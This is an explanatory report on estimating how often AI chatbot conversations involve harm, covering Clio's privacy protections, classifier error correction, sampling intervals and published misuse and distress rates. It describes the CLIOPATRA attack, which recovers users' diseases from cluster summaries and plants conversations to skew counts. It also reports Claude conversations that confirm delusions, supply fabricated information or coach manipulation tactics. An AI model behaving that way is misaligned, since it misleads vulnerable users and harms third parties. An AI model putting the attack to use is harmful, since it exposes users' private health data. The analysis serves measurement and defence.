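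Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation rather than to each person. In the worst case, ε grows in proportion to the number of conversations a person contributes, so it could be 4 instead of 0.04 for someone with 100 conversations in the data. Liu and colleagues describe protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem. Adding more noise to solve it would make small counts even less useful.

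### How well Clio's protections hold

In Anthropic's own test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the original texts contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the model's summaries. No final cluster description scored 3 or below. However, the auditing model assigned the scores, so the test would miss any leak that model failed to detect. Anthropic had checked the auditor on 1,237 examples and found it 98% accurate, but people and models had created the unsafe examples by adding invented private details, such as names and addresses, to harmless descriptions.

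CanaryBench tested a cruder kind of leak. When the summaries quoted example conversations, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and deleting text that looked like personal information reduced the leaks to zero. This is limited evidence of protection, because the deletion rules included patterns written to match the planted strings. Mehta also counted only exact copies, so a summary that described someone without naming them would not have been recorded as a leak. The high leak rate doesn't apply directly to Clio, since Clio's summaries are not supposed to quote anyone.

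*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) posed a much stronger challenge. Kairouz works at Google and also helped develop Urania. The researchers ran a local copy of Clio on public conversations mixed with artificial medical chats, then tried to learn a target's disease from the published summaries, knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom. The attack recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and when it named a disease, it was right nearly 100% of the time.

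The 65% figure comes from a copy that ran on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and analyzed about 1,000 conversations. With Claude models, the figure was 17%. Larger datasets made the attack harder. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack succeeded against Claude models for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Even 2% is a failure for a system that is supposed to reveal nothing about individuals, though it is far lower than 65%.

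Across four families of models, the attack extracted the disease from 163 clusters, and the auditing model flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score, often because they contained no names or addresses. But a cluster without those can still reveal a person's disease to somebody who already knows their age, gender and symptoms.

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania. With ε = 25, which is very weak protection, the attacker's confident answers were right 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 100% for Clio in the same test. With ε = 50, they were right 58% to 100% of the time. Differential privacy helped even at a weak setting, but replacing Clio with Urania at stricter settings would mean losing topics.

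### Anthropic's reply and the August 2026 audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported their findings to Anthropic before publishing them. They write that the company acknowledged the general risk, commented on whether such an attack was feasible, and said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access to Clio.

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a privacy audit by the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks to identify users from the clusters that Anthropic was about to release, and they identified no one. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not regard this as a privacy violation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies. A higher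 minimum would protect users better, but it would also hide larger operations. If the minimum rose to 500, an operation would appear only if it used at least 500 accounts, however many conversations it ran.

The audit assumed an attacker who works only from what Anthropic publishes. CLIOPATRA's attacker can also add conversations to the data beforehand. Anthropic considered this possibility separately and judged it impractical. The attacker would not know the research question or the sampling dates, and the planted conversations would have to be sampled and then pass review.

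Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers, or people they know, could both know about a study in advance and have a reason to plant conversations. They say the audit did not consider this combination. In their view, Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert a great many conversations, perhaps millions. They cite Anthropic's own September 2026 threat report as evidence that malicious actors do this routinely.

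The objection is a fair criticism of the audit's scope, but it doesn't show that the attack would work on Anthropic's real data. If the sample includes one conversation in 1,000, the target's conversation has a 99.9% chance of being left out, however many conversations the attacker plants. An attacker who is willing to expose any one of many people would have better odds. The audit is good evidence that an ordinary reader of the published clusters can't identify users, but it is little evidence about an attacker who can influence the clusters.

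### Planted conversations can distort the count

Anyone who can insert many conversations could also distort the statistics. Anthropic treats this as a threat to research integrity, not privacy, and considers it impractical for the same reasons. But someone who wants to inflate a category doesn't need to know the sampling dates, since a steady stream of planted conversations would affect a sample from any month.

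The rarer a harm is, the easier it is to inflate its measured share. If 2,000 of a billion conversations concern a certain kind of fraud, adding another 2,000 would double its share, while halving it would take another billion harmless conversations. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because it limits the effect of each conversation, not the combined effect of thousands. Counting accounts instead of conversations offers some protection, since an account that planted 2,000 conversations would count only once, but an attacker with many accounts could distort that count too.

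## How flagged conversations become an estimated rate

An analyst who knows a classifier's error rates can calculate the harmful share from its flag rate, using a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

### The correction

Suppose a provider has one million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier flags 90% of the harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and leaves 99.9% of the harmless ones unflagged (its specificity).

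| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The flag rate is 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.01%. Of the 1,090 flagged conversations, 90 are harmful, so the classifier's precision, the fraction of flagged conversations that are harmful, is about 8%. Precision is this low even though the classifier labels about 99.9% of all conversations correctly, because there are about 10,000 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

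Every flag falls on either a harmful conversation or a harmless one, so

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator subtracts the false positive rate from the flag rate. Dividing by the denominator corrects for the harmful conversations the classifier missed. In the example, the numerator is 0.00109 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.00009 and the denominator is 0.899, which gives 0.0001, or 0.01%.

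If a classifier flags harmful and harmless conversations equally often, the correction's denominator is zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the flag rate then contains no information about the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a real case involving a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. The check could fail a conversation only if the chatbot stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. It had a sensitivity of zero and no false positives on this batch, so the correction becomes 0 divided by 0.

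### Small errors in specificity

The analyst has to estimate sensitivity and specificity, usually by comparing the classifier's decisions with human labels. The table shows how small errors in those estimates change the corrected rate in the example.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (true) | 99.9% (true) | 0.010% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.011% |
| 90% | 99.95% | 0.066% |
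| 90% | 99.85% | −0.046% |

An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity barely changes the estimate here. But an analyst who assumes a specificity of 99.95% expects 500 false positives when there are 1,000, counts the other 500 as correct flags, and gets an estimate more than six times too high.

The last row shows an impossible negative rate because a specificity of 99.85% would produce about 1,500 false positives, more than the total number of flags. One remedy is to replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does, but readers may take 0% as evidence that there is no harm.

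Antibody surveys had the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when few people had been infected. *Assessment of population infection with SARS-CoV-2 in Ontario, Canada* estimated prevalence in late March and April 2020 at 0.5% assuming the test had perfect specificity, and at 0.08% assuming 99.6% specificity and slightly higher sensitivity.

The uncertainty in the corrected rate has three sources, which appear as three terms in its variance:

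variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/h + T² × Se(1 − Se)/k] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here F is the flag rate, T the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The classifier has processed n conversations, and people have labelled h harmless and k harmful ones to measure its errors. Suppose n is one million, h is 10,000 and k is 100. The specificity term then makes up about 99% of the variance, and the estimate is 0.01% plus or minus 0.07 percentage points. People would have to label about one million harmless conversations to reduce that margin to 0.01 percentage points, which is still as large as the rate itself. That is as much work as reading the original million.

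Most validation sets are much smaller. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The correction reduces this to 2.4%. But the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive, and the corrected figure has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points and a 95% interval from zero to nearly 10%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit that used a language model as a judge, estimated one specificity from three labelled examples, and three of its four corrected figures fell below zero.

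Correcting the rate and reporting the full uncertainty is still worthwhile. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, while corrected intervals that allowed for errors in the validation data contained it about 95% of the time. They also show how to divide a labelling budget between harmful and harmless conversations. For rare harms, nearly all of the budget should go to harmless conversations.

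### Counting a handful of cases

Even if every judgement is correct, a random sample may by chance contain too many or too few harmful conversations. Suppose reviewers find three harmful conversations in a random sample of 10,000, a rate of 0.03%. The simplest textbook 95% interval runs from −0.004% to 0.064%, which again includes impossible negative rates.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate for which the observed count is within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected count. If p is the observed rate and z is 1.96, its ends are

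[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For three cases in 10,000, this gives a range of 0.010% to 0.088%. When there are only a few cases, an analyst can also use the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events.

| Harmful conversations found in 10,000 | 95% Poisson interval for the count | As a share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.0003% to 0.056% |
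| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 0.006% to 0.088% |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 0.048% to 0.184% |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 0.81% to 1.22% |

If reviewers find no harmful conversations among n, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The chance of finding none is (1 − true rate)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when the true rate is about 3/n. Finding none in 10,000 conversations is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.03%, or 300,000 harmful conversations a month for a provider that handles one billion.

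The Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper end, about 3.8/n, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one side. The coffee chatbot's quality check caught none of 23 defects, and Zhang and colleagues give upper limits on the check's sensitivity of 13% by the simple rule and 14.3% by Wilson.

The simple rule assumes that the checker would recognize every harmful conversation. If a classifier has 50% sensitivity, zero flags in 10,000 conversations give an upper limit of 0.06%. *Universal PCR and antibody testing demonstrate little to no transmission of SARS-CoV-2* reports no positive results among 1,847 tests in a small community. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.16%, and the study's own limit, which allowed for infections the test would miss, was 0.18%.

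These intervals also assume that the conversations are independent. If all three harmful conversations came from one account, the reviewers have found only one abuser, and the true uncertainty is much larger. An analyst can allow for this by repeatedly drawing whole accounts at random from the sample, recalculating the rate each time and seeing how much it varies. The study of AI reviewers drew whole scientific papers in the same way, because comments on the same paper are not independent.

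### Filtering with a cheap model first

To save money, a provider can have a cheap model discard obviously harmless conversations and a stronger model rate the rest. Suppose that in the original example the cheap model keeps 90% of the harmful conversations and 5% of the harmless ones. The stronger model then flags 90% of the remaining harmful conversations and 0.2% of the remaining harmless ones.

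| Conversations remaining | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 999,900 |
| After the cheap model | 90 | 49,995 |
| After the stronger model | 81 | 100 |

The stronger model has to read only 5% of the conversations. A conversation is counted only if both models flag it. This raises precision from 8% to 45%, because fewer harmless conversations are counted, but it lowers sensitivity from 90% to 81% (90% × 90%), because each model misses 10% of the harmful conversations it reads.

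The second figure in that product has to be the stronger model's sensitivity on the conversations it receives, which may differ from its sensitivity on all conversations. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Microsoft, a search for eight worrying behaviors in chatbots' replies, such as claiming to be conscious. A simple classifier, tuned to catch at least 90% of cases, selected replies for a language model to judge. The language model alone had a sensitivity of 78%. If the two had missed cases independently, their combined sensitivity would have been about 70%, but it was 76%. This is probably because the language model would also have missed many of the cases that the classifier missed.

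Anthropic researchers used the same design in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) to study conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered about 1.5 million conversations down to 110,233, which the larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated. To test the filter, the researchers ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. Haiku discarded 12% of the conversations that Opus rated as moderate or severe on at least one measure.

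The filter's sensitivity was therefore 88%, measured against Opus's ratings. If Opus flagged 80% of the cases that people would, the combined sensitivity would be about 70%. The test conversations were also unusual, since Haiku kept 22% of them, compared with 7% in the main study. The study's published error bars are Wilson intervals, which account only for random sampling error and treat the models' ratings as correct.

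### Oversampling suspicious conversations

Another way to find more harmful conversations is to sample suspicious ones at a higher rate and then correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose a risk score marks 10,000 of the million conversations as suspicious, and these include 80 of the harmful ones. The other 990,000 include the remaining 20. Reviewers can read 10,000 conversations. If they choose at random from the full million, they will find one harmful conversation on average.

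If they instead read 5,000 from each group, they will find about 40 harmful conversations. That is 0.4% of what they read, forty times the true rate, so they have to weight the results. Each suspicious conversation had a 1 in 2 chance of being selected, so it counts as 2, while each of the others had a 1 in 198 chance and counts as 198. On average, the weighted total of harmful conversations is exactly 100, the true number.

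Any single sample can still be far off. About nine samples in ten will contain no harmful conversation from the unsuspicious group, so the estimate will be near 80. Most of the rest will contain one, and the estimate will be about 278. The typical error is about 64, compared with 100 for a simple random sample of the same size. Finding forty times as many harmful conversations therefore reduces the typical error by only about a third.

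The image-sharing platform Pinterest uses this method every day to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks a given rule, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). A post's chance of being sampled is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score. A language model labels the sampled posts, and the company weights each label by one divided by the post's chance of selection. The risk score affects only which posts the model labels, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

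Including the risk score made violating posts 6 to 11 times as common in Pinterest's samples. In a simulation, it narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. But raising the score to the fourth power, to favor suspicious posts much more strongly, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, because a few posts with very large weights dominated each estimate.

Pinterest normally reports the rate without the Rogan-Gladen correction. It focuses on keeping false positives rare, because when the true rate is 0.1%, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example of the million conversations, the false-positive rate is over nine tenths of the measured rate. Pinterest keeps its absolute rates confidential.

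Reweighting works only if every conversation has some chance of selection. A filter like Haiku breaks this condition because the conversations it discards never reach the stronger model. The provider could fix this by sending a random 1% of the discarded conversations to the stronger model and counting each one as 100 conversations.

### Checking a classifier without reading the conversations

Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, so it measures its labelling model's errors on the same material it wants to count. AI companies have much less freedom to do this with private conversations. They tend to test their classifiers on conversations written by a model, made public by researchers or shared with users' consent, none of which closely resemble ordinary traffic.

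Akpinar and colleagues trained their Microsoft classifiers on 47,062 replies that they had prompted from other models, leaving out role-play requests. They then tested the classifiers on conversations that users of Replika, a companion chatbot, had posted online. The simple classifier's precision fell from 76% on the original test set to 38%. Precision also falls when the behavior is rarer, so the drop doesn't prove that the classifier had become less accurate. But the language model flagged 27% of the Replika replies for claiming to have a physical body, and most of these contained stage directions like those used in role-play. The original test set had no role-play, so it could not show how often such flags are wrong.

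The researchers labelled only replies that their systems had flagged, so they could not estimate sensitivity or the true rate on the outside data. They also warn that a classifier's calibration may not carry over unchanged to live traffic.

Sharma and colleagues used real conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and one person rated 50 of them on seven measures. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and was within one level, on a four-level scale, 96% of the time. Agreement within one level is weak evidence that a count of severe cases is accurate, since it includes moderate cases that Opus rates as severe. The sample also included extra conversations that a model had already rated as severe, and 50 conversations are far too few to measure a specificity near 99.9%.

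Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when harm is more or less common in the test set than in live traffic, provided that the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. That condition is hard to guarantee. Suppose the harmful share halves from 0.01% to 0.005%, while a new game about hackers becomes popular and lowers the classifier's specificity from 99.9% to 99.88%. An analyst who still uses the old specificity will get a corrected rate of 0.027% and report that harm has nearly tripled.

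Fiedler (2026) found a similar reversal with real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, which used language models to judge how well two other models answered exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for answers from Google's Gemma 3 and 1.38 for those from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. When Fiedler used the same error rates for both models, one comparison ranked the wrong model as more accurate with high confidence. The problem is worst for poor judges because the correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. When the two add up to 1.09, the correction multiplies any mistake in the error rates by about 11.

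An alternative called prediction-powered inference starts from the rate people find in a small random sample and uses the classifier's results to make that estimate more precise. In Fiedler's simulations, a version of this method performed better than Rogan-Gladen when the judge's errors differed between models. Prediction-powered inference would help little with rare harms. A random sample of 10,000 from the million conversations would contain one harmful conversation on average. Because so few of the classifier's flags are correct, using them would reduce the estimate's variance by only about 7%.

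A provider whose enforcement staff may read flagged conversations has a better option, because it can measure precision directly and then calculate

true rate = flag rate × precision / sensitivity.

If staff read a random 500 of the 1,090 flagged conversations and found 41 harmful ones, the estimated rate would be 0.01%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.007% to 0.013%. They would not need to know the specificity, but they would have to repeat the review for each period because precision changes whenever harm becomes more or less common.

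This calculation still depends on the classifier's sensitivity, which the interval treats as exactly 90%. If abusers disguise their requests so well that the classifier catches only 10%, the true rate is nine times the estimate. To check the sensitivity, someone would have to look for harmful conversations among the unflagged ones. In the example, even at 90% sensitivity, they would have to read about 100,000 unflagged conversations to find one that is harmful.

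## Harm rates published from samples of real use

An AI company can count how often its chatbot might be harming its own users, separately from how often users try to harm other people. Sharma and colleagues did this for Claude, using about 1.5 million conversations on the consumer service Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025.

### Conversations that could mislead the user

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might give them a wrong idea of how well they would suit other roles (reality distortion). It might lead them to put pay and titles above the creative work they care about more (value judgment distortion). Or it might write a cover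 letter that stresses qualifications they aren't confident in, and they might send it unchanged (action distortion).

A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation on a four-level scale for each form of disempowerment. Shortened versions of two of the scales follow.

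| Level | Reality distortion potential | Action distortion potential |
|---|---|---|
| None | Claude gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings | The user stays in charge, and Claude helps with technical or minor tasks |
| Mild | Claude leaves a small factual error uncorrected | The user asks for direction on small decisions, such as when to send a message |
| Moderate | Claude endorses questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions |
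| Severe | Claude confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

The word "severe" describes the conversation, not its consequences. If a user with a few common symptoms fears a rare disease and Claude confirms it without caveats, the conversation counts as severe even if a doctor finds nothing wrong the next morning.

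Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for value judgment distortion appeared in about 1 in 2,100, and severe potential for action distortion in about 1 in 6,000.

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which may make disempowerment more likely but are not harms themselves. The most common was vulnerability. About 1 in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. About 1 in 1,200 showed severe emotional attachment to Claude, 1 in 2,500 showed severe dependence on it, and 1 in 3,900 showed severe "authority projection", such as treating Claude as a master or a god.

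Sharma and colleagues multiply these rates by 100 million conversations a day to show what they could mean for a large chatbot. This gives about 76,000 conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. The calculation assumes that another company's users and models would produce the rates found for Claude, which nobody has shown.

### Why the study does not measure misuse

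Before Opus rated any conversations, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded those in which disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. The researchers excluded the latter because Claude should not empower someone to carry out a harmful plan, so it makes little sense to ask whether it disempowered them.

The published rates are shares of all 1.5 million conversations, including the discarded ones. A conversation in which someone openly plans a fraud therefore counts in the denominator but can never be counted in the numerator. If such conversations became more common and nothing else changed, the published rates would fall slightly.

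The study also leaves out harm to third parties. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote users' romantic messages word for word and advised them on how many hours to wait before replying and on psychological manipulation tactics. The researchers counted these conversations because the users had handed over their own decisions, but the people who received the messages may have suffered more.

### How much the severity level matters

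Anyone who quotes a single figure from the study has to choose a severity level. The table adds the levels together, using the researchers' counts of moderate and severe conversations and Anthropic's approximate rates for mild ones.

| Form of potential | Severe only | Moderate or severe | Mild or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 0.076% | 0.48% | about 2% |
| Value judgment distortion | 0.048% | 0.53% | about 2% |
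| Action distortion | 0.017% | 0.88% | about 3% |

Action distortion is the rarest of the three if only severe cases count, but the most common if moderate or mild cases count as well. This is probably partly because a severe rating requires the user to hand over decisions in many areas of life, and privacy restrictions limited the researchers to one conversation at a time. Someone who opens a new chat for each decision could hand over all of them without any single chat showing it.

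The rows also overlap. About 7,200, 7,900 and 13,200 conversations have moderate or severe potential for the three forms of distortion. Together, these would be 1.9% of the sample if no conversation were counted more than once, and 0.9% if the two smaller groups lay wholly inside the largest.

### How far to trust the ratings

With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is small. The Wilson interval for the rate of severe reality distortion potential is about 0.072% to 0.081%. Errors by the two models could change the estimate by much more than that.

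Haiku's screening kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. If it kept the same share of severe reality distortion cases, correcting for the missed cases would raise the 0.076% figure to about 0.086%. It may have kept more of them, since severe cases should be easier to notice.

False positives could matter more. Opus rated about 110,000 conversations and found severe reality distortion potential in about 1,140 of them. If it wrongly gave that rating to 0.5% of all the conversations, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. The comparison with human ratings covered only 50 conversations, so even perfect agreement could not have ruled out an error rate of up to 6%.

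The researchers had asked the model to find users who treat Claude as an authority, but they found that it also wrongly flagged users who demanded that Claude call them "Master". When they sorted 539 flagged conversations by the role the user gave Claude, this reversed relationship was the second most common type. Some of the flagged conversations contained little more than a phrase like "Problem solved, my master" in a piece of code.

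### Signs that a user acted

For conversations with at least moderate potential, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had become real, which the researchers call *actualized* disempowerment. For example, a user might send a message that Claude drafted and then write that they regret it, or end a relationship because of a conspiracy theory that Claude endorsed.

Actualized reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. Actualized action distortion appeared in 0.018%, with an interval of 0.016% to 0.021%. About one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion also showed signs that it had happened, compared with about one in fifty for action distortion (the actualized rates divided by the moderate-or-severe rates).

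The researchers detected no actualized value judgment distortion in the sample, but they don't conclude that there was none. Their method depends on users recognizing a problem and mentioning it in the same conversation, so it would probably miss someone who regrets a breakup a month later and has little reason to return to the old chat.

For this reason, Sharma and colleagues think their estimates are probably lower bounds. This is plausible, but only if the model's positive ratings are mostly right. The study also doesn't show what would have happened without Claude. A user who already believed that the police were following them might have confronted the neighbors anyway. Claude's agreement may have made things worse, but it's impossible to tell from a transcript by how much.

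Complaints would be a poor substitute for this kind of measurement. Claude.ai users can rate a response with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which also shares the conversation with Anthropic. Conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential received higher approval than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's words or adopted its values against their own. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favorably, so a company that counted only complaints would miss most of them.

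### Differences between topics

Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for at least one form of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The rate was about 5% for society and culture and for health and wellness, and close to zero for software development. A chart Anthropic published with its summary shows a somewhat higher rate for relationships, about 9.5%.

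These percentages are about a hundred times the headline rate of 0.076%, mostly because they include moderate cases and all three forms of distortion, while the headline rate includes only severe cases of one form. Anthropic's summary says that severe potential ranges from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations "depending on the domain", where the domains are beliefs, values and actions, not topics such as health or programming.

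Signs of actual harm were much rarer in every topic. They appeared in about 0.65% of conversations about society and culture, 0.57% of those about relationships, 0.34% of those about health, and no more than about 0.1% of those about any other topic.

The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people use the service for. Suppose a provider has 100,000 conversations, of which 5,000 are about relationships. If 8% of those and 0.6% of the rest have moderate or severe potential, the total is 970, or 0.97%. If programmers then add another 100,000 conversations with no such potential, the rate falls to 0.49%, although just as many people are at risk. On Claude.ai, about 40% of conversations involved software development, so a chatbot used mainly for companionship could have a much higher rate even if its replies were no worse.

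### Whether the rate is rising

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers could not repeat their December analysis on older ones. To look for a trend, they used conversations that users had submitted with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe distortion potential rose over that period, particularly after May 2025.

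The rise came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers don't attribute it to those models. People may have become more willing to discuss personal matters, or different people may have started giving feedback.

The share of submitted conversations with distortion potential could also rise because better models give users less to complain about. Suppose users submit 1,000 conversations, of which 20 have distortion potential and 300 are complaints about broken code or wrong sums. If a new model eliminates those 300 complaints, the share with distortion potential rises from 2% to 2.9%, although the number is still 20. The trend is a good reason to repeat the measurement on random samples, but it doesn't establish that Claude misleads a growing share of its users.

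### Election misuse on Claude

A second set of figures does concern misuse, but only one kind. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations from one week. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) describes them as a random sample of US consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 21 to 27 September.

About 5.75% of the conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. About 0.002% of the conversations included requests that broke Anthropic's rules on election integrity.

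The 0.002% must be a share of the whole sample of 250,000 conversations, which comes to five. Only about 1,275 of the conversations were on elections or voting, and 0.002% of those would be a fortieth of one conversation. The five would make up a much larger share of the conversations in which election misuse is likely to occur.

| Denominator | Conversations in the sample | Five violations as a share |
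|---|---|---|
| All US consumer conversations | 250,000 | 0.002% |
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 14,375 | 0.035% |
| Elections or voting | 1,275 | 0.39% |

A headline could use either the first row or the last. The first is the better measure of how much of Claude's use violates the rules on elections, and the last is the better measure of how often people who discuss elections with Claude break those rules.

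The 95% interval for a count of five conversations runs from 1.6 to 11.7, or roughly 0.0007% to 0.005% of the sample. If Anthropic repeated the analysis and found ten, that would be weak evidence that the rate had doubled, because chance alone often produces such a difference.

Even the figure of five is uncertain, because the 0.002% may be the upper end of an interval rather than the central estimate. EconoTimes describes another of Anthropic's figures, the roughly 0.01% of conversations that asked Claude whom or what to vote for, as the upper end of a 95% interval. If the 0.002% is also an upper end, Anthropic found at most one violating request, because finding two would have put the upper end near 0.003%.

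None of these intervals include classification errors, which matter at such a low rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 50,000 harmless conversations would produce five false positives in this sample, enough to account for the entire figure. The classifier could also have missed violations, especially coordinated ones that are visible only across multiple accounts.

The definition also includes some requests that aren't harmful and leaves out some that are. In 2024, Anthropic's rules prohibited some ordinary campaigning, so a request could break them without deceiving anybody. A sample of US conversations may not include a foreign agency that writes propaganda for American voters.

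The harm rate also depends on when the sample was taken. On Election Day, 3 November, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). That is about ten times the September share. If 0.39% of those conversations had broken the rules, as in the September calculation, violations would have risen to about 0.02% of all conversations with no change in how people discussing elections behaved. Anthropic says misuse remained rare during the midterms, which would be a fair description of either percentage.

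After the 2024 presidential election, Anthropic reported that less than 1% of Claude.ai conversations in the preceding weeks had touched on elections, and that a small proportion of those had violated its policy. These figures are too vague to show whether election misuse has become more or less common since then.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. Some people probably belong to both groups, so adding the two numbers would probably overcount the people in distress.

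The severe vulnerability that Sharma and colleagues found in about 0.3% of Claude conversations isn't directly comparable to the possible signs of psychosis or mania found in 0.01% of ChatGPT messages. The first rate is thirty times the second, but that doesn't mean that Claude's users are thirty times as likely to be in trouble.

Some of the gap arises because one rate counts messages and the other counts conversations. If conversations averaged ten messages, and each affected conversation had one message with signs of psychosis or mania, then 0.01% of messages would correspond to 0.1% of conversations. Much of the rest could come from the definition of severe vulnerability, which also covers people facing several crises at once, such as a bereavement and a medical emergency, who may have no psychiatric symptoms.

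Neither company's figure measures how often AI causes harm. Measuring that would require judging the replies too, and ideally finding out what happened to the users afterwards.

### Why the rates differ so much and can't be added

The intervals below cover only sampling error. The intervals for severe potential and vulnerability were calculated for this report from the published rates and the sample size. The interval for elections assumes that Anthropic found five violations.

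| What the researchers counted | Rate and 95% interval | Unit and period | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% (0.072% to 0.081%) | Claude.ai conversations, 12–19 December 2025 | Users with evident malicious intent; harm to third parties |
| Severe value judgment distortion potential | 0.048% (0.044% to 0.051%) | Same | Same |
| Severe action distortion potential | 0.017% (0.015% to 0.019%) | Same | Same, and patterns spread over several conversations |
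| Severe user vulnerability | 0.30% (0.29% to 0.31%) | Same | Users with evident malicious intent |
| Signs of actualized reality distortion | 0.048% (0.045% to 0.052%) | Same | Effects that the user never mentions |
| Signs of actualized action distortion | 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%) | Same | Same |
| Requests that break election rules | 0.002% (0.0007% to 0.005%) | US Claude.ai conversations, 21–27 September 2026 | All other misuse; conversations outside the US |
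| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | ChatGPT users in a week, 2025 estimate | Distress that does not show in the text |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | ChatGPT messages, 2025 estimate | Same |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | ChatGPT users in a week, 2025 estimate | Implicit signs |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | ChatGPT messages, 2025 estimate | Distress that does not show in the text |

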